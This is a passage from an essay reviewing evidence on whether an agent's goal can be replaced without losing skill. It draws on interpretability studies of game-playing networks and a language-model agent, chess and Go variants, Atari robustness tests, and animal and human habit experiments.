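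Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such an agent plans. They found 59 channels that store the paths of the boxes and the agent. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels the agent solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Eight of those 37 mostly represent where the targets are. The network starts short paths at the boxes, the agent and the targets, extends them square by square, and cuts them back when they hit a wall. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

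This looks like the internal search Wentworth hoped to find, although it is specialised for pushing boxes around a grid. Because the paths start partly from the targets, an engineer might be able to redirect the agent by marking another square as a target, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. The edits that Taufeeque and colleagues scored changed the paths or the next move, so they don't show whether this would work.

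The agent's preference for short routes seems to have no separate component that an engineer could replace. The agent learned it because the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every move, but no number in the network represents that penalty. The strength of a stored path doesn't depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because paths grow only a few squares in each round of computation, so a short path joins a box to a target first. The planner's reach, by contrast, was quite easy to extend. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 one.

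### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with an explicit search, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network alone, which can choose a move without search. In positions where the network finds a single best line of play, their probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

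They also tested whether the network used this information. They altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity into the network's processing of the original position, one square at a time. Changing the activity at squares where later moves in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the odds the network gave the correct first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that this varies a lot between positions.

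Future moves can thus be decoded from this network, which uses them to choose its current move. The edits made the network worse at finding winning moves but did not give it a different goal.

Even if someone could redirect the look-ahead, the network might not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Of these puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from concepts such as king safety, it solved 72% of the puzzles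 it had been getting wrong.

The look-ahead and the preference for safe play conflicted even though both developed in training for the same objective. They would probably conflict more often if an engineer redirected the look-ahead towards a new objective, such as losing as quickly as possible, because the preference for safe play would still reflect the old one. This supports Shah's worry that redirecting a search may do little if learned habits determine much of the behaviour.

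### Goals in a language-model agent

A language model differs because the user states the goal in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on text maps of grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model had to reach a square marked "G" in as few moves as possible.

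A probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activity just before the model began to reason. It classified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly as wall, open space, agent or goal. It nearly always labelled the true goal square as the goal, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its single best guess for the goal was less than two squares from the true location on average, even on the largest grids. A simpler linear probe did much worse, with 39% accuracy on 11 × 11 grids.

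A probe could also partly decode the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The probe predicted longer plans better from activity before the reasoning, but even then it got the first five moves right only 7% of the time. The map became less accurate after reasoning, which suggests that the model's activity shifts towards the immediate choice.

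About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. This fits an agent that pursues its goal with an imprecise idea of where things are. But on an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some of this agreement would happen by chance, which weakens the evidence.

To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent. The two grids in each pair had no good first move in common, and the model chose a good move on both. The researchers then copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying it at any one of the three layers they tested changed the model's move in 0 of 456 attempts. Copying it at every layer at once did change the move when they copied it either at the text of the grid or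 just before the model's answer.

The successful edits don't reveal much about where the goal is stored. Copying all the model's activity on the grid text is nearly the same as showing it the other grid, and copying all the activity just before the answer may only copy the answer. Arghal and colleagues mention similar results from 2025, where researchers could read a feature of the prompt from a single layer but had to edit much more of the network to change behaviour. The goal's position can be decoded from one layer, but nobody has shown that the model depends on that layer to represent it.

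The model still accepts new goal positions easily, because a user can just move the "G" in the text. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. So a goal can be easy to replace through the prompt and hard to replace by internal editing. (Fine-tuning can change a model's general character more deeply, but that is a form of retraining.)

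Changing the prompt doesn't remove the model's other tendencies. When Arghal and colleagues added a key to a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. In other grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles the maze agent's attraction to the corner, in that a habit from training still influences behaviour after the goal has moved.

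### Which parts of a goal become replaceable

In most of these agents, the parts of the goal that someone could find or change were the parts that had varied during training. The maze network, for example, has channels for the position of the cheese, which varied. The researchers who trained that network also trained others with the cheese confined to smaller or larger areas. Networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or in the 2 × 2 area there, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region, but those trained with an area of 3 × 3 or larger did.

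Likewise, the positions of the targets vary between Sokoban levels, and the agent has channels that represent them. But the rule that boxes belong on targets and the penalty for each move never changed, and none of these studies found a part that an engineer could replace to change the rule or the penalty. This is what one would expect from Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits, which developed a separate part for what kept changing.

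A designer can build a place for the goal into an agent even if training doesn't create one, but the agent still has to learn how to use the goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that takes a goal as input but always explores in pursuit of the same one, in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. The agent learns a list of numbers ψ(s) to describe each state s, and acts as if its reward for being in that state were ψ(s) · ψ(g), the similarity between the state and the goal g. Training lowers this similarity for states the agent has searched without success and raises it for states along a path that reached the goal. If an engineer put in a new goal, the agent would judge similarity using descriptions it had learned while pursuing the old one.

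Changing one number can send the maze agent to a different square, so P4 is too strong if it means that training never puts any of the goal in a replaceable part. P4 remains plausible for the *kind* of goal an agent pursues, at least if that kind stayed the same throughout training. To refute it there, researchers would have to edit an agent to pursue a new kind of goal and show that it did so about as well as an agent trained for that goal from the start, a comparison none of these studies made.

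## Game-playing programs when the rules or the objective change

Games allow a fairly direct test of C1, the claim that an agent loses competence when its goal is changed and can regain it only through further learning. The rules define winning exactly, and scores and ratings measure how well a program plays. Researchers have changed the objectives, rules and starting positions of games, and each kind of change affects different parts of what a program has stored.

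| What changes | Example in chess | What the program still has right | What may now be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Pawns can move only one square at a time | What counts as winning | Predictions of what moves do, values, habits |
| Starting position | White starts without a queen | The rules and what counts as winning | Values and habits, because the positions are unfamiliar |
| Objective | Stalemate counts as a win | Predictions of what moves do | Values and habits |

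Only a change of objective tests C1 itself. The other changes still matter, because an agent with a new goal will often end up in situations it rarely met while pursuing the old one.

### Chess with altered rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess. Eight change which moves are legal, for example by banning castling, letting pawns move sideways, or letting players capture their own pieces. The ninth changes the objective: a player wins by leaving the opponent with no legal move but not in check, which in ordinary chess is a draw.

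Tomašev and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for each chess variant, using the same settings and a million training steps every time. Their study therefore doesn't show how well a network trained on ordinary chess would play under the new rules. It does support what Millidge called orthogonality in design, since one training method produced a strong player for every set of rules. The researchers had no other programs to measure these players against, so they relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

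The games also suggest what an old network would get wrong. The new moves appeared in a large share of them, and the pieces' relative values differed between variants. In one game where pawns could move only one square, Black put a knight on a square that an ordinary player would hesitate to use, because under the usual rules a pawn could advance two squares and attack two knights at once. A network that habitually avoided such squares would have missed a good move.

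### Chess at odds

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The rules and the official objective stay the same, but the task in effect changes from playing well against a near-perfect opponent to beating a fallible one. A standard network is badly suited to this because it learned to estimate results between equally strong players, and a player who is missing a queen will lose against good play. If nearly every move looks lost, the program has little basis for choosing the ones that a human would find hardest to answer.

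For games in which Leela Chess Zero starts without one of its pieces, its developers at first kept their standard networks and adjusted the search to assume a weaker opponent, a setting called contempt. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the program's Lichess rating with this setting, in games with longer time limits, at about 2800 without a knight and 1800 without a queen. The rating was about 2250 when the program started without its queen and its opponent without a knight.

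Later that year, the developers fine-tuned networks on games in which the original program started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong humans. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that a fine-tuned network then scored 15 out of 18 against a grandmaster with the same handicap. Another program, Komodo Dragon, had scored 7 out of 21 in three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

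Ratings rose at other odds too. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that by December 2024 the program was performing at 2000 to 2700 without its queen, depending on the time limit. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the program's rating at queen-for-knight odds was about 2860 in games of roughly three minutes a side.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the new networks, because the program does better against humans in faster games and its developers also improved the search and the choice of openings over the same period. None of these reports compares a standard and a fine-tuned network with everything else held equal. A forum post, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, reports that a new queen-odds network gained about 50 Elo over its predecessor against other programs, but the predecessor was also an odds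 network, and a smaller one.

Skill at one handicap seems to carry over to similar ones. The developers initially used a network tuned on knight odds for all four featured handicaps. They later trained separate networks for several of them, but in 2026 the queen-for-knight program still used a network made for rook odds. The program scored over 86% in about 300 early games against strong titled players.

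Searching more could help AlphaZero make up for an unsuitable network if a draw began to count as a win for Black. But Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that more search can worsen a program's results at queen odds. The table gives the program's win percentage against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Standard search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
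| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With standard search, the program got worse when it searched more than about 800 positions, because it began to play like an engine facing an equally strong opponent. Joshi's method keeps the simulated opponent fallible. After a set number of simulations, it freezes how often the opponent chooses each reply, while the program continues to improve its own moves. This more than tripled the win percentage at 20,000 positions without retraining the network. The assumption about the opponent was partly in the search code, where an engineer could replace it, so the program could be adapted without fine-tuning.

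### Komi and the margin of victory in Go

In Go, players score points for the parts of the board they occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. AlphaGo Zero and most programs modelled on it learned to predict only whether they would win. A win by half a point counted the same as a win by 50, so a program that was ahead would give up points to make its victory slightly safer, and often won by a small margin.

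It also explains why they handled altered komi badly. Suppose Black is heading for a 5-point lead on the board. With a komi of 7.5, White wins by 2.5, but with a komi of 0.5, Black wins by 4.5. A network that trained only with a komi of 7.5, and doesn't receive the komi as an input, gives the same evaluation in both cases. The search can correct the mistake only in simulations that reach the end of the game.

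KataGo, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, is a program designed to handle such changes. Its network takes the komi as an input, along with the rules on repeating positions and on capturing one's own stones. It can also process any board from 9×9 to 19×19, because some of its layers summarise the whole board in a way that adjusts for size. KataGo learned to use these inputs by playing itself under varied conditions:

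- About half of its games were on the full 19×19 board, and the rest were on smaller ones.
- The komi was usually within a point or two of 7, but 5% of games drew it from a range ten times as wide.
- Each game used a random choice among the permitted rules.
- In 5% of games, Black received a handicap of extra moves at the start.

KataGo also values its margin of victory. If x is its final lead in points, the search tries to maximise the expected value of

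u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the lead the network expected when the search began, and c was 0.4 for most of training. On a 19×19 board, finishing 10 points better than expected adds about 0.12. Turning a certain loss into a certain win adds 2, so those 10 points are worth about as much as a 6-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning. The second term therefore rewards KataGo for gaining points when it is already winning, but not enough to justify large risks.

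To support this, the network predicts the final margin and which player will own each point on the board. Wu trained a version without these predictions for about two days and estimated that it needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Predicting more than the win-or-loss result helped the program learn to win faster, because errors in the extra predictions showed which part of the board it had misjudged. This counts against P3, the premise that an efficient agent's model keeps only what its goal needs. An engineer could also use the extra predictions to score some new objectives, such as winning by exactly five points or holding a particular corner. But like successor features, they are reliable only if play continues as it did under the old objective.

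KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, a leading program based on AlphaZero, after the equivalent of about 1.4 years of computation on a single graphics processor, compared with about 74 for ELF. Other improvements account for much of that difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the games. Wu thought the variation "very likely" had only a limited effect on learning efficiency and strength, but he didn't train a version without it. His rating games also used only the full board with a komi of 7.5. They show that KataGo could train for many conditions and still become very strong under the usual ones, but they don't measure its strength under the others.

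### The Frostbite challenge

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. Fish are worth extra points, and the hazards include bears and cold water. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, asked readers to imagine playing it with any of these goals instead:

- get the lowest possible score
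- get as close as possible to a chosen score, such as 300, without exceeding it
- beat a friend by only a little, to spare them embarrassment
- survive for as long as possible
- die as quickly as possible
- finish each level just before time runs out
- reach the furthest unexplored level, whatever the score
- look for secret features hidden in the game
- collect as many fish as possible
- touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once
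- teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible

Lake and colleagues used the list to support their claim that people learn models of a game which they can use for almost any new goal, with little or no retraining. They contrasted this with DQN, which trained on each Atari game separately. They argued that changing DQN's goals, or even the colours of objects, would devastate its performance unless it was retrained.

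"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" lists eleven alternative goals for the Atari game Frostbite as a thought experiment, but does not measure how well people or the game-playing program DQN achieve them. It does compare how fast each learned the ordinary game. After about 924 hours of play, DQN still reached less than 10% of a professional game tester's score. Two of the paper's authors matched the tester's average after watching two minutes of expert play and practising for at most 20 minutes. However, one reviewer pointed out that people start with years of experience of similar problems, whereas DQN starts from nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that DQN's difficulty comes from having its goal mixed up with its skills.

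The goals also differ in how much skill they require. Dying quickly only takes a jump into the water, so even an unskilled agent could learn this goal quickly. Finishing each level at the last moment requires most of the skills of ordinary play plus control over timing. An agent that took a long time to learn the second goal would be better evidence for C1 than one that briefly failed at the first.

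### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) have since properly tested part of the claim about DQN in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a set of over 200 variations on Atari games, by changing values in each game's memory while it ran. Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in score.

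They took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on variations of 17 games without further training. The table gives typical scores before and after the change, and some exceptions. PPO and IMPALA are two other widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
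| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can infer the ball's height from that paddle. An agent that learned this shortcut misses the ball when the computer's paddle stops moving. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the DQN agent scored nothing even though no car was moving.

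Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, and substantially higher in 11 of those. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

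The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' networks were frozen. Some changes also removed a source of points. In Kangaroo, for example, the player scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys and their coconuts made the route to the baby safe, but PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The researchers say that agents in this game learned to prioritise attacking enemies over rescuing the baby. Removing the monkeys would lower any player's score, but it can't explain a score of zero, because the fruit and the baby were still there.

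Giving agents a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels helped them handle changes of colour. It helped much less with changes to how the game worked, although one design that used such a list kept its losses below 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

These tests didn't change the objective, so they don't confirm the part of the claim about new goals. Their results also make that part harder to test, because an agent that can fail when a paddle changes colour might fail at a new goal only because it met unfamiliar screens along the way. A good experiment would compare the agent's performance on equally unfamiliar screens under the old goal and the new one. *JAXtari* (2026) should make such experiments easier to run, because it rebuilds Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the game logic directly.

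### Language models and altered games

These programs usually keep their skill under variations that were part of their training, but often fail under small variations that were not. KataGo's designer varied the komi during training, so the program can take a new komi as another input. The paddle in Breakout never varies in colour, so making it red can ruin an agent's play. The apparent size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much worse a program will play. Exceptions include the rook-odds network that plays well at queen-for-knight odds, and IMPALA's far higher score in Star Gunner.

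General language models learn from text that describes a huge variety of games and goals, and they can read the rules of a new game before they play. If adapting to new rules or goals depends on breadth of training, these models should adapt more easily than an agent that has only played Breakout.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that language models make mistakes even at tic-tac-toe and Nim, a simple game about taking objects from piles. The researchers disguised the games by rewording the rules, positions and available moves, and had each model play 100 games per version. Performance stayed largely the same, and the declines followed no common pattern. A model that relied on remembered tic-tac-toe positions should have done much worse once it no longer recognised the game. The models' mistakes therefore seem to come more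 from reasoning during play than from badly remembered solutions, unlike many of the errors on altered puzzles. But a disguised game has the same best moves as the original, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can pursue a new objective.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) includes game variants that change the objective or the legal moves. It measured how accurately models predict the state of a game after a series of moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on checkers, 1.00 on checkers with new goals and 0.74 on a version in which players must jump when they can. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49, 0.50 and 0.15 on the same three games. New goals should have little effect on these scores, since they don't change where a piece lands. The test doesn't show whether the models could choose good moves for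 the new goals.

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players push blocks of text around to change the rules during play, including what counts as winning. For example, they can arrange the blocks to read "wall is win". Van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025) found in *Baba is LLM* that larger models did better, particularly GPT-4o, but that all of them had difficulty reasoning about rule changes. They attribute much of this difficulty to the distinction between using a word and mentioning it, which matters because the word "wall" is itself an object in the game. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

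A prompt can change what a model tries to do in a game. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, reports that a short instruction about survival can change both their behaviour and their score in some Atari games. The researchers treat this effect as a nuisance and fix the length of play to reduce it. For C1, it would be useful to study the effect directly. Researchers could ask a model to lose at checkers or to die quickly in Frostbite, and compare its skill with that of an agent trained for that goal.

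## Human experts and animal habits when the goal changes

Rats and people are better test cases for C1 than a program that plays only one game. They pursue many goals in a day and don't have time to plan every movement from scratch, so they have to rely on stored solutions. Psychologists have also been changing rats' goals in controlled experiments since the early 1980s.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

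A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. It may press because it wants the food, or it may just have a habit of pressing whenever it is near the lever. To tell these apart, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed a test called *outcome devaluation*. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works:

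1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food less attractive. They either let the rat eat its fill or give it a substance that makes it feel sick after eating.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

If the lever still delivered pellets in the last step, the rat could learn from new experience that pressing leads to food it doesn't want. Without the pellets, the rat will press less only if it knows that pressing produces this food and takes into account that it no longer wants it.

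After moderate training, rats press a lever less for devalued food than for food they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food. Extended training therefore changes a rat from something like an agent with a map and a replaceable goal into something like the model-free delivery robot, which kept rolling towards the laboratory after an engineer rewrote its reward function.

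Long practice doesn't always make behavior habitual. De Wit and colleagues cite research in which rats that had a choice of responses during training stayed goal-directed even after extensive practice. This fits the pattern in trained networks, where the parts of a goal that had varied during training were the ones researchers could change.

Devaluation tests only part of C1, because it takes away a goal without supplying another. A rat that stops pressing shows that its behaviour depends on what it wants, but not that it would be good at getting something else. A rat that keeps pressing may do so only briefly. If it has stored only the value of pressing, *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (a paper on learning theory and behavioural therapy) predicts that its behaviour will change once it has pressed and received the devalued food.

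### Attempts to train habits in people

When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, only one study, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they wanted no more. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

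De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such habits in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. In one, participants pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected one wrist in plain view. Other experiments used loud noises, points or snacks. Longer training did not make people persist more with a response that had become pointless in any of the five experiments.

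Two of the experiments closely copied the 2009 study. The table shows how much participants' pressing rate changed between the end of training and the test.

| Experiment and length of training | Average presses in training | Wanted snack, change in presses per second | Unwanted snack, change in presses per second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, one day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
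| First copy, three days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Second copy, one day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Second copy, three days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

If longer training had created stronger habits, the gap should have been smaller in the three-day groups. It was slightly larger in the first replication and almost the same in the second. In both, the data were about four times as likely if training length had no effect on the gap as if it had one.

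The second copy ended with a harder test. Participants chose which snack they still wanted to work for, and each picture then appeared for only 0.8 seconds. On average, they pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The three-day group did no worse than the one-day group, although they were more likely to report pressing without having to consciously remember to.

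De Wit and colleagues suggest several explanations. Three days may be too short to form a habit, which took people an average of 66 days in one diary study. Participants in both replications also switched between two keys, whereas the classic rat experiments used a single response. Or people may form habits in these experiments but easily override them. In an earlier study, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder responded more than other people to avoid a shock that could no longer occur, but only after extended training. Perhaps both groups had formed the habit, and only the patients had trouble overriding it. If so, stored solutions interfere with a new goal mainly when an agent's ability to plan is impaired or taken up by another task.

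Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports success with a game-like mobile app that people used in their everyday lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. However, the more engaged users were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. This test did not reveal habits.

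People do have habits outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. The habit seems to have depended on the setting, so it interfered with a change in what people wanted only where they had practised it.

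### Changed rewards and changed routes

Devaluation can show that an animal has stored more than a habit, but not what else it has stored. A moderately trained rat might plan using a map of what each action leads to. Or it might use a *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which situations will follow in the long run (the successor features described earlier extend this idea). Either would let the rat change its behavior immediately when it stops wanting the food.

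*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) uses a task designed to separate these possibilities. Participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Suppose picture A leads to B and then C, which gives a reward of 10, while D leads to E and then F, which gives a reward of 1. Participants should prefer to start at A.

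The researchers then either swapped the rewards, so that C gave a reward of 1 and F gave a reward of 10, or swapped the links, so that B led to F and E led to C. They showed participants only what happened from B and E onwards. Both changes made D the better start. Participants had to work this out without seeing A or D again, and their ability to do so depended on what they had stored.

| What the person has stored | After the rewards swap | After the links swap |
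|---|---|---|
| The total value of starting at A or D | Still prefers A | Still prefers A |
| Which pictures eventually follow A and D, and what each pays | Switches to D | Still prefers A |
| Every single link, and what each picture pays | Switches to D | Switches to D |

The middle row shows the successor representation. After the links swap, it still stores the prediction that A leads to C, and the reward at C is still 10.

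In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 such games. Their preferences shifted after a swap of links, though less than after a swap of rewards, and did not shift in control games where nothing changed. No single row in the table predicts this pattern. Momennejad and colleagues found that a mixture of the last two rows fitted best. It combined the preferences that stored predictions would produce with those that planning would produce. People also answered more slowly after a swap of links, as they might if they were planning more.

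Another possible explanation is that people find new rewards easier to learn than new links. The second experiment tested this by having participants choose between rooms in an imaginary castle. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a final room that participants previously had no reason to enter. The links stayed the same, but participants now needed to choose differently at the second step, and therefore at the first step too. They practised only the second step.

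People did about as badly when a change in rewards also changed the best choices at the second step as they did when the links changed. When the rewards changed but the best second-step choices did not, the odds that someone correctly changed their first choice were about 1.9 times as high as when both changed, and about 2.2 times as high as when the links changed. This suggests that learning links was not the only difficulty, since people should otherwise have handled both kinds of reward change equally well.

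The new-reward condition tests C1 almost directly, since it changes only what is worth pursuing. People adapted well when they could reach the new target by a route they had already practised, and less well when the route needed a new step. The corridor robot had the same trouble when it evaluated the pharmacy using predictions it had learned while heading for the laboratory. But people's performance was only partly impaired, since many still found the new route without having practised its first step.

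The environments were tiny, and planning three steps ahead is easy compared with planning a career or a chess game. Momennejad and colleagues also note that other mixtures could explain the results. For example, people might mentally replay the new information during pauses and use it to update their stored predictions. It is also uncertain whether habits are based on stored values, as is usually assumed. In the app study, people who relied more on stored-value learning in a separate task tended to be *less* habitual, though this result was exploratory.

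### Experts under new rules

Experts have more stored knowledge than a few days in a laboratory can produce. In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *Inflexibility of Experts* that superficial changes to how the game looked impaired novices more, while changes to its deeper structure impaired experts more. According to *Expertise as mental set*, a paper on creative problem-solving, experts had particular trouble with the change to the bidding procedure.

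The experts still beat the novices at the altered game, so any extra trouble the new rules caused them was smaller than their original lead. Their skill carried over in part, as one would expect if only some of their knowledge depended on the bidding rules.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game, at which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair objection to concluding that experts are inflexible people, but it is less of a problem for the argument from stored solutions, which implies that an expert at one task will not be an expert at a slightly different one. The experiment is more seriously limited as a test of C1 because it changed the rules and not the objective.

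*Expertise as mental set* describes another study, in which participants read about a new tax law that disqualified some standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly, so their experience seems to have hurt their performance, at least on the first attempt.

Experts' memory also depends on familiar situations. *Applying Expertise to Problems*, a textbook chapter, summarises studies in which chess players briefly saw a position and then tried to reconstruct it. Experts did far better than novices when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon, who ran one of these studies, attributed the difference to experts remembering up to 50,000 patterns. Both players in a real game are trying to win, so these patterns come from play directed at that goal. Someone who played chess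 for a different objective would often reach positions for which they had no patterns, although the memory test doesn't show how much worse they would play.

### The shorter checkmate

A stored solution can also keep people from finding a better one, which psychologists call the *Einstellung effect*. In the original experiments, from the 1940s and 1950s, people had to measure out amounts of water with jugs. After five problems that all had the same solution, 64% of participants failed a problem that needed a different and simpler one, compared with 5% of people without this practice. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports that many of those who failed claimed the problem was insoluble.

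Bilalić and colleagues measured the effect in strong chess players. They gave the players unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position that contained both a five-move smothered mate, a famous checkmate that young players learn early, and a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a nearly identical position in which one bishop was on a different square, ruling out the smothered mate. Weaker players saw only this second position.

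| Players | Strength, in standard deviations above the average rated player | Found the three-move win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | more than 5 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
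| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

When the familiar solution was available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, masters about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters as badly as Class C players. The familiar solution lowered these players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so large that the weaker player would normally have no chance of winning a game. Other experts who saw both solutions badly underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter win.

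Asking for the shortest win changes the goal slightly. In an ordinary game, a checkmate in five moves is as much a win as one in three, so players have little reason to prefer the shorter one. The experiment can therefore be read as showing that masters with a perfect stored solution for the old objective performed badly at a slightly different one. But the effect doesn't require a new goal. A second experiment, with other positions, asked only for the best move, which is what players normally look for, and familiar moves again kept many of the experts from finding better ones.

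The masters had not lost any knowledge, since all of them found the shorter solution once one bishop was moved. They weren't careless either. Everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who didn't find it gave up after about eight or nine seconds, which was about as long as the successful players had searched. Because they already had a satisfactory solution, they had no sign that their search had failed.

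The grandmasters did best, whereas they should have done worst if practice simply made people more rigid. Bilalić and colleagues think they did best because they had also learned the rarer solution well enough to recall it within a few seconds. (Their perfect score may be partly luck, since the statistical model fitted to the results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of success.) If the researchers are right, knowing more solutions protects an expert from rigidity as long as one of them suits the new objective. It would help less with an objective that no chess player practises, such as losing as quickly as possible.

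### Accepting a goal and pursuing it well

People take on arbitrary tasks every day, which suggests that their planning is easy to redirect. De Wit and colleagues' volunteers started working foot pedals after a short explanation and a £10 payment, and most of what they had to learn took only a few attempts. People can also quickly change what they pay attention to. In an example from Amir and colleagues, someone crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and what the signal shows, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The same person can do one straight after the other. But these tasks are new subgoals, so, like Wentworth's example of the colleague with many odd jobs, they are weaker evidence about replacing a final goal.

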